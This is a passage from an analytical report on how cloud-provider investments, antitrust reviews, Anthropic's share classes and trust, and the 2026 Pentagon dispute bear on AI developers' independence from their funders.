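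The risk to the provider is smaller than the size of the investment suggests. One provider noted in an internal analysis that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. Another provider said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two deals as linked, and one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

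The investment still has value to the developer, which would have to buy compute from someone anyway, but the developer loses the choice of where to spend the money. A developer with $4 billion free of conditions can ask every provider for a bid each year, but it has little reason to do so if it has committed to spend that amount with one of them.

Switching also becomes harder as the developer spends the investment on the investor's cloud, because engineers adapt their software to the investor's chips. Nvidia's and Amazon's programming platforms each work only with their own company's chips, so changing chips means rewriting part of the code. Moving large amounts of data to another cloud can also incur fees. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Azure, and FTC staff found a sign that it was still moving 17 months later. That sign was a single change to the public code of an old model, which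 shows that some work remained but not how much.

A developer that needs more money has a reason to return to an existing investor. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner, as well as its primary cloud provider, and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. The investment therefore came with closer technical ties, although Anthropic kept its right to use other clouds.

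### What the commissioners disagreed about

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to let the staff publish its report. In the agency's press release, then-chair Lina Khan warned that deals between big tech firms and AI developers could tie developers to one provider, leave smaller companies without the resources they need to build AI, and expose confidential information in ways that harm competition.

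The two Republican commissioners supported the account of the contracts but dissented from the section on their possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation because the study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships. He advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He also warned against regulating AI too early but agreed that the FTC must ensure large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken future competitors.

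Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the study left no doubt that the three cloud providers play a significant role in how AI develops. Concerned about free speech, she suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies contain terms or design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. A cloud contract could pass an investor's content rules on to a developer, but she gave no example of one that had.

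Ferguson's objection is fair on competition, since the staff interviewed no rivals or customers and said they had not assessed the effect on the market. The objection matters less for the two developers' independence, because the investors' rights to advise, to receive secrets and to be paid for compute are in the contracts, and no commissioner disputed them. The documents show less about how often the investors used these rights, though the staff found that it varied.

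### Britain's test of material influence

The CMA asked more narrowly whether each partnership gave the investor enough power to count as a merger. British law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to materially affect a company's commercial policy, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve its goals. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy. The highest, a controlling interest, usually means a majority of the votes.

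An investor can gain material influence through votes, board seats or other arrangements. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. This helps in judging independence, because an investor may never need to object if the developer anticipates its objections.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) applied the material influence test to the supply of compute. A supply contract can confer material influence if it makes the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can affect the developer's commercial policy. The CMA looks for exclusivity and for terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology. It applies the same reasoning to contracts for distributing models through a cloud platform.

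The CMA took none of the four partnerships further, for different reasons:

| Partnership | Decision | Influence found | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Small stake and several suppliers |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | No conclusion | Too little business in the UK |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No votes and several suppliers |
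| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | High material influence since 2019 | No recent change in the level of control |

The French developer Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds convertible into less than 1% of the company and supplied a modest part of Mistral's compute. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticized the CMA for considering the case at all. It argued that the dependency test was so vague that almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer could come under suspicion, and that the test might discourage such investments.

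The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was below a quarter. The decision is often mistaken for a finding that Anthropic was independent. Anthropic's UK turnover would very likely exceed £70 million today, since that is less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the CMA generally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public, so it would need a new deal.

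The CMA did reach a conclusion on Google, finding no sign in internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. The companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters. Other investors had consultation rights similar to Google's and might want different things. The CMA also found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. In 2023 Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider and bought other compute from Google, and it sold its models directly and through more than one cloud.

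OpenAI's position was much weaker. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft could use its control over compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but changed its account in September 2024. It described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, whose names the CMA withheld, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. OpenAI had a reason to complain, because it was by then negotiating with Microsoft over compute and its corporate structure, but the CMA also found support in Microsoft's own documents.

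The published examples of Microsoft's influence concern sales. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI consulted Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead, although the other company later built a product using OpenAI's API. The requirement to use Azure also made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies on other clouds. The CMA deleted many details, but nothing it published suggests that Microsoft decided which models OpenAI built or what research it did. OpenAI decided what to build and launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers.

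The CMA examined the week of Altman's dismissal and described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver", because OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

Despite these findings, the CMA could not act on influence that Microsoft had held since 2019, because the time limit had passed. It had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI had no products on sale in the UK. It could intervene only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control. In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, the two companies relaxed Microsoft's exclusivity so that OpenAI could buy new compute elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, though OpenAI's API still had to run on Azure. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

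TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' suspicion that government pressure on regulators to favor economic growth influenced the decision. The legal reasoning is enough to explain the result, and the CMA stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Linklaters' *The rise of intelligent partnerships* counts five British investigations of AI deals, of which only the hiring of Inflection's staff qualified as a merger. A law that tests for a change of control is poorly suited to influence that grows with each cloud contract.

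### What the two developers owed by late 2026

The sums the FTC studied now look small. The best figures are in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $276.2 billion. Anthropic must pay this whether or not it uses the compute, but only as the providers deliver the capacity. The filing puts Anthropic's possible spending on compute at up to $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

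OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, so public information about its commitments comes mainly from announcements and press reports from 2025 and early 2026. Later negotiations may have changed those commitments, and they are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's minimums.

| Developer | Supplier | Commitment | Supplier also a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Yes |
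| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion (reported) | Not known to be |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both added suppliers, partly through further circular deals. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon that same month and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic's promised purchases were at least six times Microsoft's investment, and OpenAI's additional purchases were at least twice Amazon's.

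Anthropic can afford such bills more easily than it could a year earlier. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost it about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Revenue for that half-year was $16.3 billion, so these costs came to about $9 billion. The minimum commitments equal about eight and a half years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is counting on growth to afford them, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time.

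### Whether several suppliers restore bargaining power

A developer with several cloud suppliers can refuse an unreasonable demand from one and take new work to another. The CMA's decisions give this some support. The regulator found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, which had another large supplier, but that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI, which had long depended on Microsoft alone. It reached no conclusion about Amazon, Anthropic's primary cloud provider. OpenAI's position improved once it could buy compute elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered new compute contracts first.

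The cloud providers also need the developers. A provider that has built data centers for Anthropic would have trouble filling them quickly if Anthropic left, and its own customers want Claude. Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their stakes in Anthropic by harming it. They can threaten to withhold computing capacity, but actually withholding it would be expensive and, if they had promised it, would probably breach a contract.

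These advantages help a developer most when it is choosing where to buy more compute, and less with compute it has already committed to buy. If Anthropic moved all its work from Amazon to Google, it would pay Google for the new capacity and still owe Amazon at least $110 billion as Amazon delivered what Anthropic had already ordered. Anthropic might be able to resell some of the Amazon capacity or negotiate a way out, but Amazon would have more bargaining power.

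The other suppliers would also need spare capacity to replace one that left. Amazon accounts for 40% of Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds. If spending is a fair guide to capacity, Google and Microsoft would have to supply about two thirds more than they had promised to make up for losing Amazon. With five suppliers of equal size, the other four would need to supply only a quarter more. Adding suppliers therefore helps, but three may be too few when chips are scarce. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, which makes moving easier than it was for OpenAI in 2019, but its engineers have to keep several versions of their software working.

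Using more suppliers can also let more competitors learn a developer's plans. Anthropic's three main cloud providers are all shareholders that build their own AI models, and each can infer something about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders. OpenAI's contract with Oracle carries less of this risk because Oracle does not sell a leading model of its own. Anthropic can use competition among its providers to negotiate on price, but it has less bargaining power over anything all three want, such as faster growth in cloud use.

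A developer could go further and own its data centers. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up some of its own, which would reduce its need for cloud providers. But it would still have to buy chips, and according to 2024 reporting cited by the FTC staff, Amazon did not supply its chips to other companies' facilities. Anthropic would also have to pay for buildings and equipment long before they brought in any revenue. Zinner notes that some of the companies that supply its compute already lend to it, so borrowing the money could create another tie to them.

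## Anthropic's share classes and trust

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it, but none of them has a say in who runs it. Anthropic's share classes separate financial ownership from voting rights, and a trust elects most of its directors. No other AI developer has published more elaborate clauses to protect its independence.

### Who paid for the company

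Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Much of the early money came from rich individuals interested in AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led the first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put in about $500 million in 2022. Dario Amodei later said that he had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, and the buyers got a large block of Anthropic shares but no influence over the board.

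Google invested soon afterward, and Amazon followed in September 2023. According to court documents that the press reported in March 2025, Google then owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. It also planned to invest another $750 million through convertible debt, which may not have counted toward the cap. Later funding rounds diluted Google's stake as fast as Google's own investments increased it.

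In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it went public at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, less than 7% of the company. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale on the same terms.

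*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after these sales. A last batch of new shares then slightly diluted their combined 28%. Amazon bought nothing in November; its stake comes from earlier investments, including notes that converted into shares when the company listed.

Some of the November money replaced money the buyers had already promised. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion of conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from it. AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an investment of up to $5 billion that depended on its chips being delivered and installed. Anthropic now has this cash and no longer has to meet the conditions for it.

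Suppliers keep other rights, though. Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock since November. Such contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The dispute with the Pentagon, covered in the next section, gives some evidence of how investors behave when Anthropic is in trouble.

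The offering made Anthropic less dependent on any one investor. The company expects to raise about $117 billion after costs. It has $70.7 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute, due in the 12 months after the end of September. At that rate, the proceeds would cover these payments for about 20 months even if Anthropic earned nothing.

### Five classes of stock

The prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

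| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, plus Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | No | Elects a majority of directors |
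| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The Class F share, the newest and most unusual part of the structure, always carries 50.1% of the general vote, whereas an ordinary supervoting share loses voting power as a company issues more stock. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's statement that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

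The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still win any general vote that needs a simple majority.

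A majority of the founders in the group must agree on how to cast the vote. If they can't, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public Class A holders. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so if only three remained, two could direct its vote.

The group consists of the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It leaves out Ben Mann, though the company says it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

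Anthropic created its supervoting share late in its life as a private company. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* that the company asked stockholders to approve the change in September. The investors agreed to lose influence weeks before a listing that would make their stakes much easier to sell, which presumably helped persuade them. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

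### The trust's design and slow start

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little to oblige its directors to put the mission first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as an addition to that legal form. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would hold a special class of stock and use it to elect a growing number of directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years.

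The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran charities; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. That left three trustees for more than a year, until the trust added Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, in June 2025.

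The trust was slow to fill board seats too. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. It gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026 and had filled all four seats by mid-April. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and the trust had not replaced him when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. Directors chosen by the trust had therefore held a majority for a little over five weeks.

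### Who elects the directors

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists who elected each director before the offering. Combined with Zinner's account of the new charter, the list shows what changed.

| Directors in October 2026 | Elected before the offering by | Elected since by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
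| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred stockholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust, with an extra check on one seat |

Razavi is a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists, and the preferred shareholders' right to fill her board seat ended with that conversion. The venture funds lost their only reserved seat, and the founders gained a third seat.

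Investors once had more power than a single vote on the board. Earlier versions of the charter required certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have approved these matters alone. The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 no longer contained the rule.

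The extra check applies to one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for this seat, and can also refuse to let the trust remove that director without alleging misconduct. After either refusal, the employees decide by vote.

This could matter if the trustees wanted a board that would slow the company down and the founders objected. The founders can fill three seats and the trust can freely fill three. Control of the board would then depend on the designated seat, for which a committee that includes Daniela Amodei can reject the trust's candidate. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees but exempts companies in which one party elects most of the board. The trust's power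 to elect most of the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee that can reject its candidate.

The employees would then have to choose between the trustees and their own managers. They aren't neutral, because many of them own Anthropic stock, which would probably fall if the company slowed down. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, with a sale of their shares pending, and almost all of them sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety, though, and a vote on one director is a much smaller matter than the dismissal of a popular leader.

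If they rejected the candidate, the seat might stay empty while the trust looked for another, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive had an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would break the tie. The rule already mattered in the months after Kreps left, because the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three.

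The trust still has considerable power. It proposes the designated director, and no account of the filing includes a right for the committee to install its own candidate. The trust can also remove its other three directors without anyone's approval. Investors have none of these powers, and Amazon would have no part in electing directors even if it doubled its stake.

### Selling the company

Under Delaware law, a merger needs approval from the board and then from stockholders with a majority of the votes. Directors elected by the trust can block it at the board vote if all four seats are filled, and the founders can block it at the stockholder vote with their 50.1%. An ordinary merger therefore needs the support of at least one trust director and a majority of the founders, unless the founders split and the public decides.

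A hostile bidder could try to buy shares directly from the public, but even if it bought every Class A share the founders don't own, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. If the founders disagreed, the bidder could win three board seats, but the trust would keep its four. Buying Class N shares, which normally gain votes in such a sale, would only divide the same 49.9% among more shares.

Once the founders' share expires, Class A holders would elect the three seats, and Anthropic would split its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A buyer would need several annual elections to replace all the directors ordinary stockholders can elect. Staggered boards make directors less answerable to stockholders, which is why most large American companies have abandoned them and presumably why Anthropic chose one.

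Before the offering, the trust also had a right to advance notice if a majority of the shares was about to change hands, which it could use to get its directors to block a bid. Amazon could use its own advance notice to prepare a bid.

### Changing the trust's powers

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It justified this by calling the trust an experiment, and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but did not say how large they were. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might own enough stock to take part in such a change. Another fear was that an activist fund could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell its shares once the price rose.

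*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, identified two ways to change the trust's stock under the charter Anthropic had filed in Delaware. One required 85% of the votes of all stock with general voting rights, excluding the trust's own. The other required agreement from the founders, holders of half the stock from the first funding round, and holders of three quarters of the remaining voting preferred stock.

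Both routes excluded non-voting preferred stock, so Amazon and Google could not use theirs to weaken the trust. The founders could block the second route by themselves, and the first if they and their allies had more than 15% of the votes. Under the charter, the worry about big tech investors was therefore largely misplaced. The post still called Anthropic's public description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these majorities, but suggested that the company might instead have been describing the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public.

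By September 2026 the charter had become stricter, according to loops. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock now required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The trust had apparently also joined a voting agreement, which was private too. Such an agreement could require the trust to use its charter rights in a particular way.

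After the prospectus came out, debate shifted to the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. If the power to overrule the trust covers only the designated seat, it would affect one director in seven. If founders and employees could rewrite the trust's powers altogether, the trustees could oppose the founders only while employees supported the trustees.

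Outside investors have less influence over Anthropic than they did in 2024. Strategic investors have no general vote, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. This clearly helps Anthropic stay independent of its funders, but it makes the trust less independent of the people it supervises.

The trust holds the only Class T share, so Delaware's separate class vote on certain charter changes gives it some protection of its own. A merger can sometimes replace a charter without such a vote, but the board must approve the merger first.

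Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending or passing to the wrong holder, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share. As the MPower case showed, those provisions leave directors a great deal of discretion.

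### Delaying a model

No class of stock carries a vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic's executives run the company and the board supervises them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

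The board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official and former Microsoft finance chief. Both hold trust seats. The committee is not publicly known to have anything like the OpenAI safety committee's right to halt a release.

The trustees would have to work through the directors to stop a launch that management wanted. They can give advice, and before the offering they had a right to advance notice of some events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If advice failed, they could replace directors, and the new board could instruct the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him. Each step takes time, and the last one would need four votes. A company can release a finished model in a day, so trustees who first heard of a problem shortly before launch would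 probably act too late.

The structure works much better when management wants the delay than when management has to be forced into it. No stockholder can order a launch or vote out the directors who postponed it, and Amazon and Google could complain but not vote. Stockholders could sue, but the public benefit statute would probably protect the directors. Anthropic's leaders can therefore give up revenue for safety with less fear of their investors than the leaders of almost any other public company.

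### Objections to the trust

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first five trustees. Frazier thinks this could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only Shah remains from that group. The trustees now appoint their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

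Turnover removes the founders' direct choice but not all of their influence. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives the notice, though notice doesn't give it a veto. Short terms also make it easy for a majority of trustees to drop an awkward colleague. The trust is also not fully separate from the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with management, though nothing suggests that the prospect affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. A rule requiring a gap of a few years between the two roles would have removed that reason.

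The trust also answers to very few people. Anthropic can enforce the trust's agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Amazon and Google might qualify if non-voting shares count toward that stake. Members of the public can't sue, and Anthropic has no known equivalent of the agreement that lets California take OpenAI to court.

Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only four are in office, so three make a majority. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. Together, three trustees and four founders could therefore elect the whole board, subject to the committee's check on one seat.

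Some experts worry instead that such guardians are too secure. The law professor Jesse Fried gave *Fortune* (2026) the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of the brand's social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. Fried said the board's members could act regardless of the damage to Unilever, and "they couldn't easily be removed". Several American states pulled nearly $1 billion in pension money out of Unilever. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered, and *Fortune* compares it with OpenAI's nonprofit board before 2025.

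The comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair, because its public investors knew the terms before they bought, and they still paid $93.5 billion. Those who dislike the trustees' decisions can sell. There is also some evidence that founder control doesn't generally hurt stockholders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so the gap may reflect which companies get such shares more than the effect of the shares themselves.

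Mowshowitz makes the criticism that matters most for AI safety. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees are Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have experience in global health, national security, economics and science, but none made a career in AI safety. Christiano, a former trustee, did, and the trust has not replaced him with anyone of similar background. The directors the trust chose come mainly from business.

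Trustees who can't judge a model's risks for themselves need advisers outside the company, or at least a right to hear from its safety staff without managers present. Anthropic's researchers could explain the technology to them, but those researchers work for the managers the trust is supposed to check. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty in 2023. A defender could answer that the trustees' main task is to judge people, and running a central bank or a large scientific project may teach someone more about resisting pressure than training models does.

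The trust's formal purpose is also broader than safety. Anthropic describes its role as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Those goals include stockholders' returns, so a trustee who took the role literally would weigh what a delay would cost stockholders as well as the danger of a launch. The trust is not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed management. This could mean that the trustees and management have agreed on everything important, or that they settle their disagreements in private.

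## Anthropic's investors in the 2026 Pentagon dispute

Amazon and Google had no votes at Anthropic in February 2026, when its leaders refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors, and some investors wanted the conflict to end.

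Most of what is known about the investors comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in the first week of March. The dispute is much better documented, because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce emails and memos.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only by contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch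 off a model it had delivered.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and let the department use it "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

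The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). But he added that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the military's plans than about whether a supplier could prohibit these uses.

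On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it didn't, he might designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He might also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. On Thursday he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

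### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

On Friday afternoon, February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

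The last part of Hegseth's announcement directly threatened Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, because both also sell to the military. Taken literally, it would have stopped them from renting compute to Anthropic and from offering Claude to their own cloud customers. The government's lawyer conceded at a hearing in March that this part had no legal effect, but the investors did not know that when the announcement came out.

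OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday to supply AI for classified work. Sam Altman said OpenAI also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon agreed with these principles. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI nevertheless opposed the designation and said it was working to have it removed.

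For some investors, OpenAI's gain partly offset Anthropic's loss. Amazon and Nvidia were both investing in OpenAI as well.

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4 and was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the department, Amodei wrote that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic went to court on March 9.

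### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Lin struck down the designation under one of the two laws and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies. The government's appeal against the March order was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

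Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reports some disagreement within the administration after Lin's decision, but the Pentagon kept to its position. A federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, then upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted.

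Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, but it had not decided by November 20. Anthropic cannot supply the military systems that the surviving designation covers, even as a subcontractor. Other agencies can use Claude, and military contractors can use it in their other work.

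If the Washington ruling stands, it could affect developers that have never dealt with the Pentagon. The government would be able to treat a limit on how customers use a model as a security risk, and investors could reasonably ask about such limits before investing.

### What the investors did

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that several large investors had become involved by March 4. The same day, Albergotti's (2026) *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* described a meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Only the industry group's letter is on the record.

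| Investor | Reported conduct | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth | Two unnamed people (Albergotti) |
| Amazon | Jassy discussed the dispute with Amodei | Two unnamed people (Reuters) |
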